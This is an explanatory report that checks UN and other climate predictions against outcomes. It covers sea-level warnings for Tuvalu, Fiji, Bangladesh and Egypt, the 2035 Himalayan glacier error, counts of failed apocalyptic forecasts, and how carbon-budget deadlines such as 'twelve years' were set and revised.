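O'Raifeartaigh wrote in The Irish Times that people were being forced out of Tuvalu, presumably referring to the Falepili Union, a treaty that Australia and Tuvalu signed in November 2023 and that took effect in August 2024. Under it, Australia offers permanent residence, with the right to work and study there, to up to 280 Tuvaluans a year, chosen by ballot. Australia also recognises that Tuvalu will remain a state even if it loses its land to the sea, and promises help after disasters. In return, Tuvalu must get Australia's agreement to any security arrangement it makes with another country.

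The first ballot ran from 16 June to 18 July 2025. It drew 8,750 registrations, including family members, from a country of roughly 10,600 people. The first migrants reached Australia that December.

Those figures show that most Tuvaluans want the option of leaving, not that the country is being evacuated. Nobody has ordered people to go, applicants don't have to show that the sea has harmed them, and visa holders may return whenever they like. Australia's wages, schools and hospitals would attract applicants from many small islands that face no danger from the sea. At 280 people a year, moving the whole population would take about 38 years even if nobody were born in the meantime. The government is also investing so that people can stay, and has added about seven hectares of raised land to Funafuti, the capital atoll.

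"Forced to evacuate" describes some places in Fiji more accurately than it describes the whole country. In 2014 the residents of Vunidogoloa, a coastal village of about 140 people, moved roughly two kilometres inland after years of flooding and erosion. They had little choice, but they moved within their own country. By 2022 the government had listed 42 more villages that might need to move within five to ten years. Fiji has about 900,000 people, and its main islands are volcanic, with peaks above 1,000 metres, so rising seas could ruin much of its coast without threatening the nation's existence.

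O'Raifeartaigh's sentence would be defensible if it said that rising seas have forced some Fijian villages to relocate and that many Tuvaluans are preparing to leave a country they fear will become unlivable.

### Bangladesh, the Nile Delta and wheat

The flooding figures in the story were estimates for a sea-level rise of about a metre, or two metres for Egypt's farmland. The sea has risen by about 11 centimetres so far, so nobody can yet say whether those estimates were right. Events since 1989 show how much factors other than sea level also affect a coast.

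Bangladesh has not lost a sixth of its land. Rivers carry large amounts of silt to its delta, and in 2008 the Center for Environmental and Geographic Information Services, a research institute in Dhaka, reported from satellite images that the country had gained about 20 square kilometres a year since 1973. The new mudflats do not make up for the villages farmers lose to riverbank erosion or the coastal fields damaged by salt. Many Bangladeshis have moved after cyclones and floods, but far less than a quarter of the population has left because the sea covered their land.

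Egypt had about 2.6 million hectares of farmland in 1990 and more than 3.5 million by about 2020, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The growth came from irrigating desert, so it does not mean the Nile Delta is safe. Parts of the delta's coast have eroded badly, mainly because the Aswan High Dam traps the silt that used to replenish them. Salt water is also moving into some low-lying soil.

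The claim that Dust Bowl drought would return to the wheatlands has fared poorly so far. American farmers harvested 32.7 bushels of wheat per acre in 1989, a bad year, and about 51 in 2024. Better varieties and farming methods explain much of the gain, and yields can rise even when the weather gets drier. Severe droughts have occurred, including one in 2021 that cut Canada's wheat harvest by more than a third, but none has lasted for most of a decade, as drought did in the 1930s. The other half of the claim, that Soviet harvests could boom, has fared better. The Soviet Union was one of the world's largest grain importers, and Russia is now the largest wheat exporter. Most of that change followed the end of collective farming, so climate can explain only a small part of it.

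### Whether control was lost in 2000

Reading C, that the greenhouse effect would be beyond human control after about 2000, can't be tested with instruments, because none measures control. UNEP, Brown's own agency, said this October that a temporary rise above 1.5°C is now unavoidable but that "countries can still limit peak warming", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). If nothing people did after 2000 mattered, countries could not still do this.

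The narrower version of reading C says that some particular harm became unavoidable in 2000. If that harm is warming of more than 1.5°C, the date was too early. Forster and colleagues estimate that from the start of 2026 people could emit 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and keep an even chance of staying below that limit. People emitted roughly 1,000 billion tonnes between 2001 and 2025, counting land use, so the remaining budget at the end of 2000 was about 1,100 billion tonnes, or some 35 years of emissions at the rate of the time. The estimate is rough because the budget also depends on methane and other gases, but no plausible correction would reduce it to zero.

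Brown said it was too late to stop a change of about 3°F (1.7°C). That change was not yet physically locked in, because the world had warmed by only about 0.6°C in 1989 and an immediate end to emissions would have kept it near that level. If Brown was measuring from pre-industrial times and meant that governments would never act fast enough, his judgement looks sound, since warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C even in UNEP's lowest remaining scenario.

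### Claim by claim

| Claim | Measured outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading A:** rising seas would destroy entire nations by 2000 | Sea level rose about 2.6 cm by 2000, and no nation was lost | False |
| **Reading B:** unless the warming trend reversed by 2000, rising seas could destroy nations at some later date | The trend did not reverse; sea level is up about 11 cm; every nation still exists | Condition met, outcome open |
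| **Reading C, broad:** after 2000, nothing people did would affect the climate | UNEP said in 2026 that countries can still limit peak warming | False |
| **Reading C, narrow:** after 2000, people could no longer prevent some particular harm | Brown named no harm; for 1.5°C, about 35 years of emissions remained | Too early for 1.5°C, otherwise untestable |
| Warming of 1 to 7°F in 30 years | About 1.0 to 1.3°F by 2019 | Correct, at the bottom of the range |
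| Too late to stop a change of about 3°F (1.7°C) | Human-caused warming of 1.37°C by 2025 | Wrong as physics in 1989, likely to come true |
| Seas will rise by up to three feet, enough to cover the Maldives | About 11 cm; the Maldives has gained land, mostly by dredging | Rise undated; three feet would not cover the country |
| Flooding in Bangladesh and Egypt, and the cost of protecting the US east coast | The sea has not risen nearly as far as the estimates assumed | Untested |
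| Dust Bowl drought in North American wheatlands, better Soviet harvests | Higher US yields despite severe droughts; Russia now the largest wheat exporter | Drought not borne out so far; harvests up, mostly for other reasons |

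## UN predictions of harm by a named year, and counts of failed predictions

Noel Brown gave governments a deadline for acting but did not say when the harm would occur. Other UN officials and bodies have named a year by which it would occur, which makes their claims easier to check. The best known are a 1982 warning of worldwide catastrophe by 2000, a figure of 50 million environmental refugees by 2010, and a 2007 statement that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. Critics include such cases in lists of failed predictions, and two researchers have counted predictions of climate apocalypse more systematically.

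### Catastrophe by 2000

In May 1982, governments met in Nairobi to mark ten years since the Stockholm conference that led to the creation of UNEP. Mostafa Tolba, an Egyptian plant scientist, was the agency's executive director. According to the official record, UNEP's *Report of the Governing Council* (1982), he told delegates that nations could begin to use the world's resources "rationally and fairly", or carry on as they were and face by 2000 an environmental catastrophe as "devastating and irreversible as that of nuclear war". The better-known version, which the online magazine spiked (2024) repeats, ends "as any nuclear holocaust" but gives the same year and scale of harm. UN officials write up speeches in indirect speech, so the popular wording may be closer to what Tolba said.

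Tolba's prediction was conditional on nations carrying on as before. Both spiked and President Trump, in his 2025 speech to the General Assembly, left out that condition. Trump also said that the official had predicted a global catastrophe from climate change. Cormac O'Raifeartaigh accepted that description in The Irish Times and replied that the prediction was arguably wrong about timing. The UN record doesn't support that description. When Tolba listed what was undermining the planet's capacity to meet people's needs, he named lost farmland, shrinking tropical forests, pollution and waste. He did worry about the climate, but earlier that year he described the risk in conditional terms, telling Robert Lamb in *An Interview With UNEP's Chief* that carbon dioxide "could" cause a greenhouse effect which, "if it occurs", could alter the climate and affect food production.

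The record contains no calculation behind the year 2000. UNEP had prepared a paper on environmental trends over the next ten to fifteen years, a period ending a little before 2000, so Tolba probably chose the turn of the century as a convenient round date. He also had reason to speak dramatically, because the agency was short of money. In *A 'second Stockholm'*, a newspaper report from the opening day, Matheson called the conference a possible "make or break" point for UNEP. Tolba saw warning people as part of his job, and in *Alarm bells ringing*, a 1976 newspaper article, he called it UNEP's responsibility "to ring alarm bells for the future". Yet he had told Lamb that decision-makers did not want "an endless string of doomsday prophecies" and needed hard facts and figures. Some delegates in Nairobi seem to have agreed, complaining that pessimistic projections had perhaps led governments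 to waste scarce resources on the wrong measures.

No catastrophe resembling the aftermath of a nuclear war occurred. Between 1982 and 2000, the world's population grew from about 4.6 billion to 6.1 billion, average life expectancy rose by several years, and food production grew faster than population. The losses on Tolba's list did continue, especially in tropical forests.

Governments largely carried on as they were on forests, soils and fossil fuels, so the condition of Tolba's forecast mostly held, and the forecast was false. The ozone layer was an exception, because governments agreed to protect it in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, with a good deal of help from Tolba. That gives some force to the defense that governments heeded him. Tolba made a similar argument in 1992, when he told reporters that the environment had deteriorated since the Stockholm conference but would have been in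 even worse shape without it (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

UNEP does not seem to have corrected or explained the statement. When Trump revived it in 2025 and said that "stupid people" had made the UN's predictions, Axios asked UNEP and the IPCC for comment for *Greatest con job* (2025), and neither replied immediately. Few people noticed the speech in 1982. The Christian Science Monitor's *Preserving our planet* remarked that the conference had come and gone "with so little publicity". President Daniel arap Moi of Kenya warned at the same meeting that present trends would lead to "total collapse", but he gave no year and is hardly ever quoted now.

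### Fifty million refugees by 2010

In October 2005 the Bonn institute of the United Nations University, a network of research institutes headquartered in Tokyo, issued a news release. The news site Mongabay edited and republished it as *Environmental refugees to top 50 million in 5 years* (2005). The release begins with "predictions" that by 2010 "as many as 50 million people" would be fleeing places where the environment was slowly getting worse.

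The university was repeating other people's predictions to argue that governments should recognise a new category of refugee. Janos Bogardi, the institute's director, noted that many specialists disliked the term "environmental refugee" because people usually move for several reasons. He added that most of these people stay in their own country.

The figure of 50 million came from Norman Myers, an environmental scientist at Oxford. In 1995 he estimated that there were already at least 25 million environmental refugees, and he thought the number could double by 2010. His figures included people driven out by drought, exhausted soil and deforestation as well as by climate change. Carbon Brief's *Missing migrants?* (2011) reports that Myers called his numbers a "first cut assessment" that required "heroic extrapolations".

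Stephen Castles, a migration researcher at Oxford, told the BBC that Myers's figure was "absolute nonsense". He said Myers had worked out which areas a given rise in sea level would affect and assumed that everyone there would leave. Myers rejected the criticism. He said he had interviewed governments, agencies and scientists and visited refugee camps, and he called the number "very cautious". Hannah Smith of the Climate Outreach and Information Network told Carbon Brief that Myers had really estimated how many people were exposed to climate risks, which is useful to know but is not a forecast of how many will move.

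Other people dropped the qualifications as they repeated the figure. A day after the release, a news story preserved as Resilience's *50m environmental refugees by end of decade, UN warns* (2005) said that rising seas, spreading deserts and shrinking water supplies "will create" up to 50 million refugees. The next day, the broadcaster RFE/RL (2005) described the 50 million as an estimate from a UN University report. A map on UNEP's website had the heading "Fifty million climate refugees by 2010", according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in CounterVortex's *Still no 50 million climate refugees, skeptics gloat*. The heading used "climate" instead of "environmental" and omitted "as many as".

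The dates attached to the estimates also changed. Myers had put forward 200 million as a possible figure for 2050, but in 2008 Srgjan Kerim, president of the UN General Assembly, estimated that there would be 50 to 200 million environmental migrants by 2010, according to a Spiegel article reposted by Weekly Intercept (2011). The Migration Policy Institute's *Climate Change and Migration* moves the date later instead, crediting the university with an estimate of 50 million by 2050.

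In April 2011 the journalist Gavin Atkins compared UNEP's map with census data and found that some of the places it marked as dangerous were growing quickly. Many newspapers took this as proof that the refugees did not exist, but census totals cannot show that. If a region has 300,000 more births than deaths in a year and loses 100,000 people to drought, its population still grows by 200,000. People who move within a country do not change the national total.

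Whether the prediction failed depends on who counts as a refugee and over what period. Bogardi told reporters in 2005 that environmental decline already displaced up to 10 million people a year, and five more years at that rate would make 50 million. Weather disasters displaced more than 20 million people in 2008 alone, according to UN and other figures cited in *Climate migration will not wait for scientific certainty on global warming* (Steiner, 2011). If everyone who fled a flood for a few weeks counts, the prediction was too low. But most readers would take "fifty million climate refugees" to mean people whom climate change had driven out for good, and Castles said there was no evidence that anything like that number had been forced to move. The heading on the map was wrong, and the sentence in the news release is too vague to be judged right or wrong.

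Achim Steiner, who wrote that defence, was UNEP's executive director at the time. The agency had taken the map down, and *UN Embarrassed by Forecast on Climate Refugees* (Bojanowski, 2011) quotes a spokesman as saying "It is not a UNEP prediction". Steiner wrote that a UNEP-collaborating centre in Norway had produced the map, and that UNEP had asked for its removal because it "over-simplifies the message". IISD (2011), which reports on UN environmental negotiations, instead summarised his position as being that UNEP had withdrawn the map after media reports treated its contents as findings of UNEP and the UN. The two explanations may both be true, but UNEP had hosted a map with a number and year in its heading, and Steiner never plainly said that the number had been wrong.

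### Himalayan glaciers by 2035

The IPCC has more elaborate checks than a press office, but in 2007 it made the best-documented error of the three. One paragraph of its 938-page volume on climate impacts stated that Himalayan glaciers were receding faster than those anywhere else. Raloff's *IPCC admits Himalayan glacier error* quotes the paragraph's claim that, if the present rate continued, the likelihood of them "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" was "very high". Readers who knew the panel's vocabulary would have taken this as a strong claim, because the IPCC uses "very likely" for a chance above 90%.

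New Scientist revealed in January 2010 that the date came from a 1999 interview with a scientist (Vaughan, 2010, *UN climate scientists review Himalayan glaciers claim*). The conservation group WWF repeated it in a report that was not based on peer-reviewed research, and the IPCC's authors took it from that report, according to *Glaciologist responds to doubts over Himalayan melt* (Sustainability Matters, 2010).

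A neighbouring sentence probably had a different origin. Glaciologists who traced the paragraph found a 1996 estimate that the world's glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350. The IPCC paragraph applied the same two areas to the Himalayas, where glaciers cover only about 30,000 square kilometres. It gave the year as 2035, apparently because someone scrambled the digits when copying them. The two sentences also contradicted each other, since glaciers that had disappeared could not still cover 100,000 square kilometres.

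We can already reject the claim that the Himalayan glaciers will disappear by 2035. The average Himalayan glacier is very roughly 60 metres thick, and the ice has thinned by about half a metre a year since 2000. "If the present rate continues", most of it will last for more than a century. To vanish in the 28 years after 2007, the ice would have had to thin by about two metres a year, even on the highest and coldest slopes. Georg Kaser, a glaciologist at the University of Innsbruck, had warned about the 2035 figure before the scandal broke, according to AsiaNews' *UN panel now says Himalayan glaciers may not disappear by 2035* (2010).

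In late 2009 the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, defended the panel by dismissing as "voodoo science" an Indian government paper that questioned the alarm about the glaciers. On 20 January 2010 the panel's leaders conceded that the paragraph relied on "poorly substantiated estimates" and that its drafters had not properly applied the panel's standards of evidence (IPCC 2010). They regretted the error but gave no better date, and they stood by the wider conclusion that mountain glaciers would lose ice faster during the century and that water supplies would suffer. Berini (2010), who defends climate science against sceptics, called the response "far from exemplary", although he also thought it was cherry-picking to use one mistake in a very long document against the whole field. Later that year outside scientific academies reviewed the IPCC's procedures, and in 2011 the panel adopted a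 written process for correcting errors.

The claim appeared in a chapter and, in part, in a technical summary, but not in the Summary for Policymakers that governments approve line by line. The panel already required authors to check the quality of every source. Following that rule would have caught the mistake, but they did not follow it.

Current estimates put the loss much later and vary with emissions. In 2023 the International Centre for Integrated Mountain Development, an intergovernmental body in Kathmandu, reported that glaciers in the wider Hindu Kush Himalaya region would lose 30–50% of their 2015 volume by 2100 if global warming reached 1.5–2°C, and could lose up to 80% with about 4°C of warming. The centre also found that the glaciers had lost ice 65% faster in the 2010s than in the previous decade. The IPCC was right that the glaciers were shrinking, but its date for their disappearance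 was too early by a century or more.

### A count of 79 predictions

These cases are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how often dated predictions go wrong. To try to find out, David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University collected 79 predictions of climate-caused apocalypse made since the first Earth Day in 1970 for their paper *Apocalypse now?* (2021). They compared the year of each prediction with the year it named, and noted whether the forecaster was a scientist and mentioned any uncertainty. They also counted internet search results for each prediction to measure its visibility.

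Carnegie Mellon University's *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a press release about the study, gives the main results:

| Finding | Figure |
|---|---|
| Predictions that had expired by the end of 2020 | 48 of 79 (61%) |
| Expired predictions that came true | 0 |
| Predictions with no mention of uncertainty | About 43% |
| Scientists' predictions that mentioned uncertainty | 81% |
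| Other people's predictions that mentioned uncertainty | Under half |
| Average time until the apocalypse, 11 predictions from before 2000 | 22 years |
| Average time until the apocalypse, 68 predictions from after 2000 | 21 years |

The university summarizes the last two rows as "the apocalypse is always about 20 years out". That is true of the averages but misleading about individual predictions. At least 37 of the later predictions must have expired by the end of 2020, even if all 11 of the early ones had, and each of those 37 looked ahead 20 years at most. If they looked ahead ten years on average, the 31 predictions still open must have averaged about 34 years to bring the overall average to 21. The collection therefore seems to combine many short-range predictions with fewer long-range ones, and most of the expired ones are short-range.

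Rode and Fischbeck also found that predictions that didn't mention uncertainty produced more search results. Rode concluded that the most visible voices are often the least qualified. This is plausible, though fame could explain part of the pattern. Prince Charles, one of the two forecasters named in the release, would have attracted headlines no matter how carefully he phrased his warnings.

Neither the abstract nor the release lists the 79 predictions or describes how the researchers searched for them, so Brown's 1989 statement may or may not be one of the 11 from before 2000. If Rode and Fischbeck included it and scored it as a failure, they relied on reading A, in which the nations were to vanish by 2000. On the other readings the harm has no date, so the warning doesn't belong in a count of harms that did not happen by their predicted dates.

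### The Competitive Enterprise Institute's list

The Competitive Enterprise Institute is a free-market think tank in Washington that campaigns against climate regulation. In September 2019 it published a list of predictions compiled by Myron Ebell, who directed its energy and environment work, and Steven Milloy, a long-standing critic of environmental science. Ebell and Milloy asserted that none of the apocalyptic predictions whose dates had passed had come true. The Washington Times (2019) reported on the list while national leaders were in New York for Climate Week.

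Ebell and Milloy describe their list as a collection of especially wild predictions by notable people in government and science, and do not claim that it is a fair sample. Their introduction survives in a later repost, *Wrong Again 50 Years of Failed Ecopocalyptic Predictions* (Ebell and Milloy, 2022). In it, they also thank Tony Heller, a blogger who rejects mainstream climate science, for finding many of the newspaper clippings first. The clippings cover famine by 1975, a new ice age, acid rain, the ozone layer and an ice-free Arctic, and include the Associated Press story about Brown.

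Several of these predictions have nothing to do with global warming, and a few are warnings that governments acted on. In 1974 chemists warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments then phased the gases out. The chemists were right about the danger, and the phase-out prevented the worst of it. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Didn't the First Earth Day's Predictions Come True?* attributes the failure of some predictions from 1970 to faulty logic, and of others to the changes they prompted in what people did.

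Such lists also share entries, so five of them provide much less than five times the evidence of one. spiked's article on failed predictions includes both Tolba and the 1989 warning. Washington Policy Center (2022) went further than Ebell and Milloy and stated that every prediction of imminent global environmental disaster since the first Earth Day had proved false. Collecting only the failures can make such a claim look true. The ozone warning might have been a counterexample, but these lists don't distinguish a disaster that people prevented from one that was never going to happen.

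### What 0 out of 48 is worth

Rode and Fischbeck's result invites a calculation. In the eighteenth century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance that the next trial succeeds when someone knows only the results so far:

chance of success next time = (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

With no successes in 48 trials, the rule would give the next prediction of climate apocalypse a 2% chance (1 ÷ 50) of coming true. However, this collection of predictions breaks most of the assumptions the rule depends on.

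Laplace assumed that every trial provides fresh evidence. The release describes Prince Charles and Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, as "serial failed forecasters". Later failures add little information when one person repeats a mistake or when people copy a prediction from each other. Nobody knows how many independent judgements the 48 predictions represent, and the result depends heavily on that number.

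| Independent predictions among the 48 | Chance from Laplace's rule |
|---|---|
| 48 | 2.0% |
| 24 | 3.8% |
| 12 | 7.1% |
| 6 | 12.5% |

The rule's starting point also makes little sense here. With no trials it gives 1 ÷ 2, so it treats the first person to predict the collapse of civilisation by a certain year as having an even chance of being right. This makes the 2% too high, while counting the same forecasters more than once makes it too low, and the count alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

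The predictions also differed in kind. In July 2009 Prince Charles said that the world had 96 months left to avert irretrievable climate and ecosystem collapse. Like Brown's ten years, this was a deadline for action. It passed in 2017, but the prince had not said that the collapse would come that year. If Rode and Fischbeck scored warnings like this one as false when the deadline passed, some of their 48 failures are predictions that nobody can yet check.

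Ebell and Milloy's list also can't show how often environmental predictions come true, because they selected failures. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 predictions, of which 300 came true, and a critic prints the 30 most embarrassing failures. Applied to those 30, Laplace's rule estimates a success rate of 1 ÷ 32, or about 3%, although the real rate was 30%. The critic would have found 0 successes out of 30 whatever the real rate was.

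Statisticians know the reverse of this problem, which climatechange.ie's *The Forecaster's Dilemma* describes. When journalists judge forecasters only after a disaster, someone who always predicts disaster looks brilliant, because the many false alarms on ordinary days aren't counted. Critics who collect only predictions of disaster make everyone who made one look foolish, because they leave out the accurate forecasts of ordinary change. A fair comparison would include all the forecasts from a given group of people, with the probabilities they gave (a later section covers how to score them).

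Finally, a prediction of human extinction could never be counted as correct, because nobody would be left to count it. Rode and Fischbeck write that apocalyptic forecasts are "observed only in their failure". Suppose that all 48 predictions had been of human extinction and that each had a 10% chance of being right. Humanity would have had about a 0.6% chance of surviving them all, but anyone alive to count would find that 0 of 48 had come true. They would find the same if none of the predictions had ever had any chance. So if people take their own survival as given, the count can't be used to determine whether the predictions had a 10% chance or none.

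Some philosophers reject the inference that survival tells us nothing because we could not observe our own extinction. A prisoner who survives because all fifty marksmen in a firing squad miss should suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could not have observed any other outcome. On this view, being alive after 48 predictions of extinction would be good evidence that the predictions were bad. The dispute matters little for the UN warnings, because people would survive to observe the disappearance of the Maldives, 50 million refugees or even a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war.

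### What the count still supports

Selecting predictions because they failed is a much smaller problem for Rode and Fischbeck than for Ebell and Milloy. Researchers could easily miss a modest prediction that came true, but not a global catastrophe that arrived in the predicted year. The real number of successes among predictions that name a year for worldwide climate disaster is therefore very likely zero, however the researchers found their examples.

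This record gives readers good reason to put little weight on the next claim of that type, unless its author offers evidence that earlier forecasters lacked. A few per cent would be a generous estimate of its chance of coming true. The record is also a reason to distrust a confident tone. Rode says that Ehrlich has described some predictions of environmental collapse as having "near certainty". If a forecaster is right to be 90% sure of each of three independent predictions, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand.

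The count is much weaker evidence about other claims in climate science. Fischbeck thinks that the underlying science has "many solid results", and that forecasters go wrong when they leap from a physical change to its consequences for people. Rode and Fischbeck give the example of sea level rise, which may not cause the predicted flooding if people adapt. The Maldives, for instance, has adapted by adding dredged land. Rode and Fischbeck would like scientists to regularly make smaller, shorter-range predictions and state the uncertainty, so that the public can learn how far to trust them. The WMO's yearly temperature forecasts already come close to this.

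The count also doesn't show whether the 31 predictions still open at the end of 2020 will fail. Most of them probably look further ahead than the ones that failed, and people who choose a distant date may be more careful than people who expect catastrophe within ten years. Each needs checking against the evidence for it. The IPCC's glacier date, for example, is still about nine years away, but glaciologists rejected it in 2010 by comparing the thickness of the ice with how fast it was melting.

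## Deadlines for action and how they were revised

A deadline for action is calculated from several inputs that are choices: which temperature to stay under, with what chance of success, and how steeply emissions could fall once governments began cutting them. If any of these changes, the date moves, whereas glaciologists could test the IPCC's 2035 date for the Himalayan glaciers by measuring ice. UN officials, and scientists working closely with them, have named a series of deadlines for action since the 1960s. This autumn UNEP announced that the world had missed the most important one for the 1.5°C limit.

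### From a temperature limit to a date

Most of the deadlines people now quote go back to the IPCC's special report *Global Warming of 1.5°C* (2018), which governments requested when they adopted the Paris Agreement. Its budget calculation can be roughly broken into four steps.

1. In 2006–2015 the world was on average 0.97°C warmer than in 1850–1900, which left 0.53°C before the limit.
2. Methane and other gases would take up part of that room. Allowing about 0.14°C for them leaves 0.39°C for carbon dioxide.
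3. Each thousand billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45°C, so 0.39°C corresponds to about 870 billion tonnes, counted from 2011, the middle of the period.
4. People emitted about 290 billion tonnes from 2011 to 2017. That left about 580 billion from the start of 2018.

The IPCC's budget of 580 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide gave an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. For a 66% chance, the IPCC had to allow for a climate that responds more strongly to carbon dioxide, which cut the budget to 420 billion tonnes. People were then emitting about 42 billion tonnes a year, and at that rate the smaller budget would last ten years, until the end of 2027.

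That date assumes that emissions stay level for ten years and then stop overnight, which nobody expected. If they stay level for a while and then fall in a straight line to zero, the total is:

total emitted = yearly emissions × (years of delay + half the years of decline)

With the 2018 figures, the part in brackets has to equal ten. If the cuts began at once, the world had twenty years to reach zero, the same figure the IPCC gave. After a five-year delay it had ten years, and after an eight-year delay only four. The deadline for starting therefore depends on both the carbon budget and a judgment about how steep a decline is feasible, so people who disagree about feasibility will name different dates from the same budget.

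### What the choice of method is worth

The IPCC wrote in 2018 that better understanding and methods had added about 300 billion tonnes to its estimate of the remaining carbon budget since its fifth assessment. Without them, the budget for a 66% chance would have been about 120 billion tonnes, or a little under three years of emissions, and would have run out in late 2020. The fifth assessment's own figures give a similar result. It had allowed 400 billion tonnes from 2011, and people had emitted about 290 billion of them by 2018, which left about 110 billion.

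The earlier budgets came from climate models that started in the nineteenth century, so any error in how the models treated past emissions or warming carried over into the remaining budget. In 2018 the IPCC started instead from measured warming and estimated how much more carbon dioxide would produce the last half degree. This is a sounder way to measure a small remaining budget, but the change moved the date by seven years in a single publication.

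Other choices matter almost as much. The 0.97°C in step 1 is an estimate of past warming in air temperature over the whole planet. Some records use water temperature over the oceans and have gaps in the Arctic, so they show less past warming and leave more room for further warming. All the rows below assume emissions of 42 billion tonnes a year.

| Estimate | Chance of staying below 1.5°C | Budget (billion tonnes) | Counted from the start of | Years | Runs out |
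|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth assessment, carried forward | 66% | about 120 | 2018 | 3 | late 2020 |
| IPCC 2018 | 66% | 420 | 2018 | 10 | end of 2027 |
| IPCC 2018, other temperature measure | 66% | 570 | 2018 | 14 | mid-2031 |
| IPCC 2018 | 50% | 580 | 2018 | 14 | late 2031 |
| Forster and colleagues 2026 | 50% | 130 | 2026 | 3 | early 2029 |
| Friedlingstein 2026 | 50% | 170 | 2026 | 4 | about the end of 2029 |

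The IPCC put the uncertainty from the climate's response alone at 400 billion tonnes in either direction, or nearly ten years of emissions. Asayama and colleagues describe clocks on the websites of a Canadian university and a Berlin research institute that count down to the second. Such clocks give a false impression of how precisely anyone knows the date.

The last two rows are the latest estimates. Laurence Tubiana, France's climate ambassador during the Paris negotiations, uses the shorter one in *Keeping to 1.5C of warming is no longer possible* (Tubiana, 2026), where she writes that the budget will last roughly three years. By the formula, with 130 billion tonnes left, emissions would have to fall in a straight line from today's level to zero in about six years. That means cutting nearly 7 billion tonnes every year, about three times the drop in fossil emissions that the pandemic caused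 in 2020.

These budgets are also smaller than the 2018 estimate implied. People emitted roughly 330 billion tonnes from 2018 to 2025, so if the 2018 estimate of 580 billion had been right, about 250 billion would remain. Researchers have since lowered the estimate by around 100 billion, partly because warming has sped up. Later revisions have removed two or three of the seven years that the 2018 revision added to the deadline.

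### "Twelve years"

The IPCC published its special report on 8 October 2018. The same day, the Guardian ran a story by Jonathan Watts headlined "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". The phrase does not appear in the report, though two of the IPCC's findings could be its source.

Asayama and colleagues trace the "12 years" deadline to the IPCC's statement that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. Counted from 2018, that range is 12 to 34 years, so "12 years" is its early end. The middle of the range was a little after 2040, because the world had warmed by about 1°C by 2017 and was warming by about 0.2°C per decade.

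The 12-year deadline may also refer to an emissions milestone. In the pathways that kept warming to about 1.5°C, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reached net zero around 2050. Since emissions had grown after 2010, this meant roughly halving them in the 12 years to 2030.

The year 2030 means different things in the two findings. In the crossing range it is a date when the world might pass a temperature threshold, while in the emissions milestone it is the date by which half of the work has to be finished. On this second reading, governments had to begin in 2018 to finish half by 2030. Neither finding means that governments had twelve years before they needed to act, or that a catastrophe would arrive in 2030.

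Myles Allen, a physicist at Oxford who helped write the special report, made this objection in an article for The Conversation in April 2019. He asked campaigners to stop saying that something terrible would happen worldwide in 2030, and added that the halving meant starting at once, with no guarantee of success. By then the slogan had spread well beyond newspapers. Asayama and colleagues link it to the proposed Green New Deal in the United States, the school strikes, the protest group Extinction Rebellion and the British parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. In March 2019 a UN press release on a General Assembly meeting had the headline that only 11 years were left to prevent irreversible damage, whereas the earlier countdown had been to passing 1.5°C.

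Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020), by the environmental law scholar Jesse Reynolds, calls the slogan a widespread misrepresentation or misinterpretation of the IPCC. That is fair about the wording, but the date has held up better than the critics might have expected. Forster and colleagues estimate that warming was 1.37°C in 2025, and at the current rate it would reach 1.5°C in about five years, around 2030. The slogan used only the earliest year in the IPCC's range, and that year now looks like the best estimate.

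### The sequence

The deadlines below are the best known apart from Noel Brown's 1989 window. Three of them did not come from the UN, although people often cite them as if they had.

| Speaker | Date set | What was to happen | What happened | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U Thant, UN Secretary-General, 1969 | About 1979 | Governments would form a partnership on arms, the environment, population and development | No such partnership, though governments created UNEP in 1972 | UN warnings naming 2000 |
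| Rajendra Pachauri, IPCC chairman, 2007 | Before 2012 | Governments would act on emissions | No binding treaty at Copenhagen in 2009; fossil emissions rose by about a tenth | Peak by 2015 |
| Nobel laureates at St James's Palace, 2009 | 2015 | Emissions would peak, for 2°C | Fossil emissions paused for about two years, then rose | Peak by 2020, for 1.5°C |
| UNEP, 2016 | Before 2020 | Emissions would peak, for 1.5°C | Emissions rose until 2019 | Halving by 2030 |
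| Christiana Figueres and co-authors, 2017 | 2020 | Emissions would begin to fall | They fell because of the pandemic, then rebounded | Peak before 2025 |
| Journalists and campaigners citing the IPCC, from 2018 | 2030 | Halve emissions, or stay below 1.5°C | Date still open; carbon dioxide emissions at a record in 2026 | An 18% cut by 2030, with overshoot |
| IPCC, 2022 | Before 2025 | Emissions would peak, for 1.5°C | 2025 emissions about equal to 2024's | Cuts from 2025, with overshoot |
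| Simon Stiell, head of the climate convention's secretariat, 2024 | April 2026 | Governments would submit much stronger plans | About two-thirds submitted plans, most of them weak | Overshoot, then a return to 1.5°C |

U Thant's warning has the same form as Brown's. He told UN members that they had "perhaps ten years left" to set aside their old quarrels, and he feared that the problems would then grow beyond anyone's capacity to control. The passage became famous because *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a best-selling study of population and resources, printed it at the front. U Thant was thinking of the arms race and population growth at least as much as pollution, so the passage is not a climate warning. But it shows that a UN official could arrive at "ten years" and "beyond control" two decades before Brown without any calculations about carbon.

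"If there's no action before 2012, that's too late," Pachauri told reporters in Valencia in November 2007, when the IPCC released the last part of its fourth assessment. He didn't say what it would be too late for. The year mattered diplomatically because the first set of emission limits under the Kyoto Protocol ended in 2012 and governments needed a successor. The assessment itself gave a different range of dates, with carbon dioxide emissions peaking between 2000 and 2015 in the strictest group of pathways, which held warming to 2.0–2.4°C.

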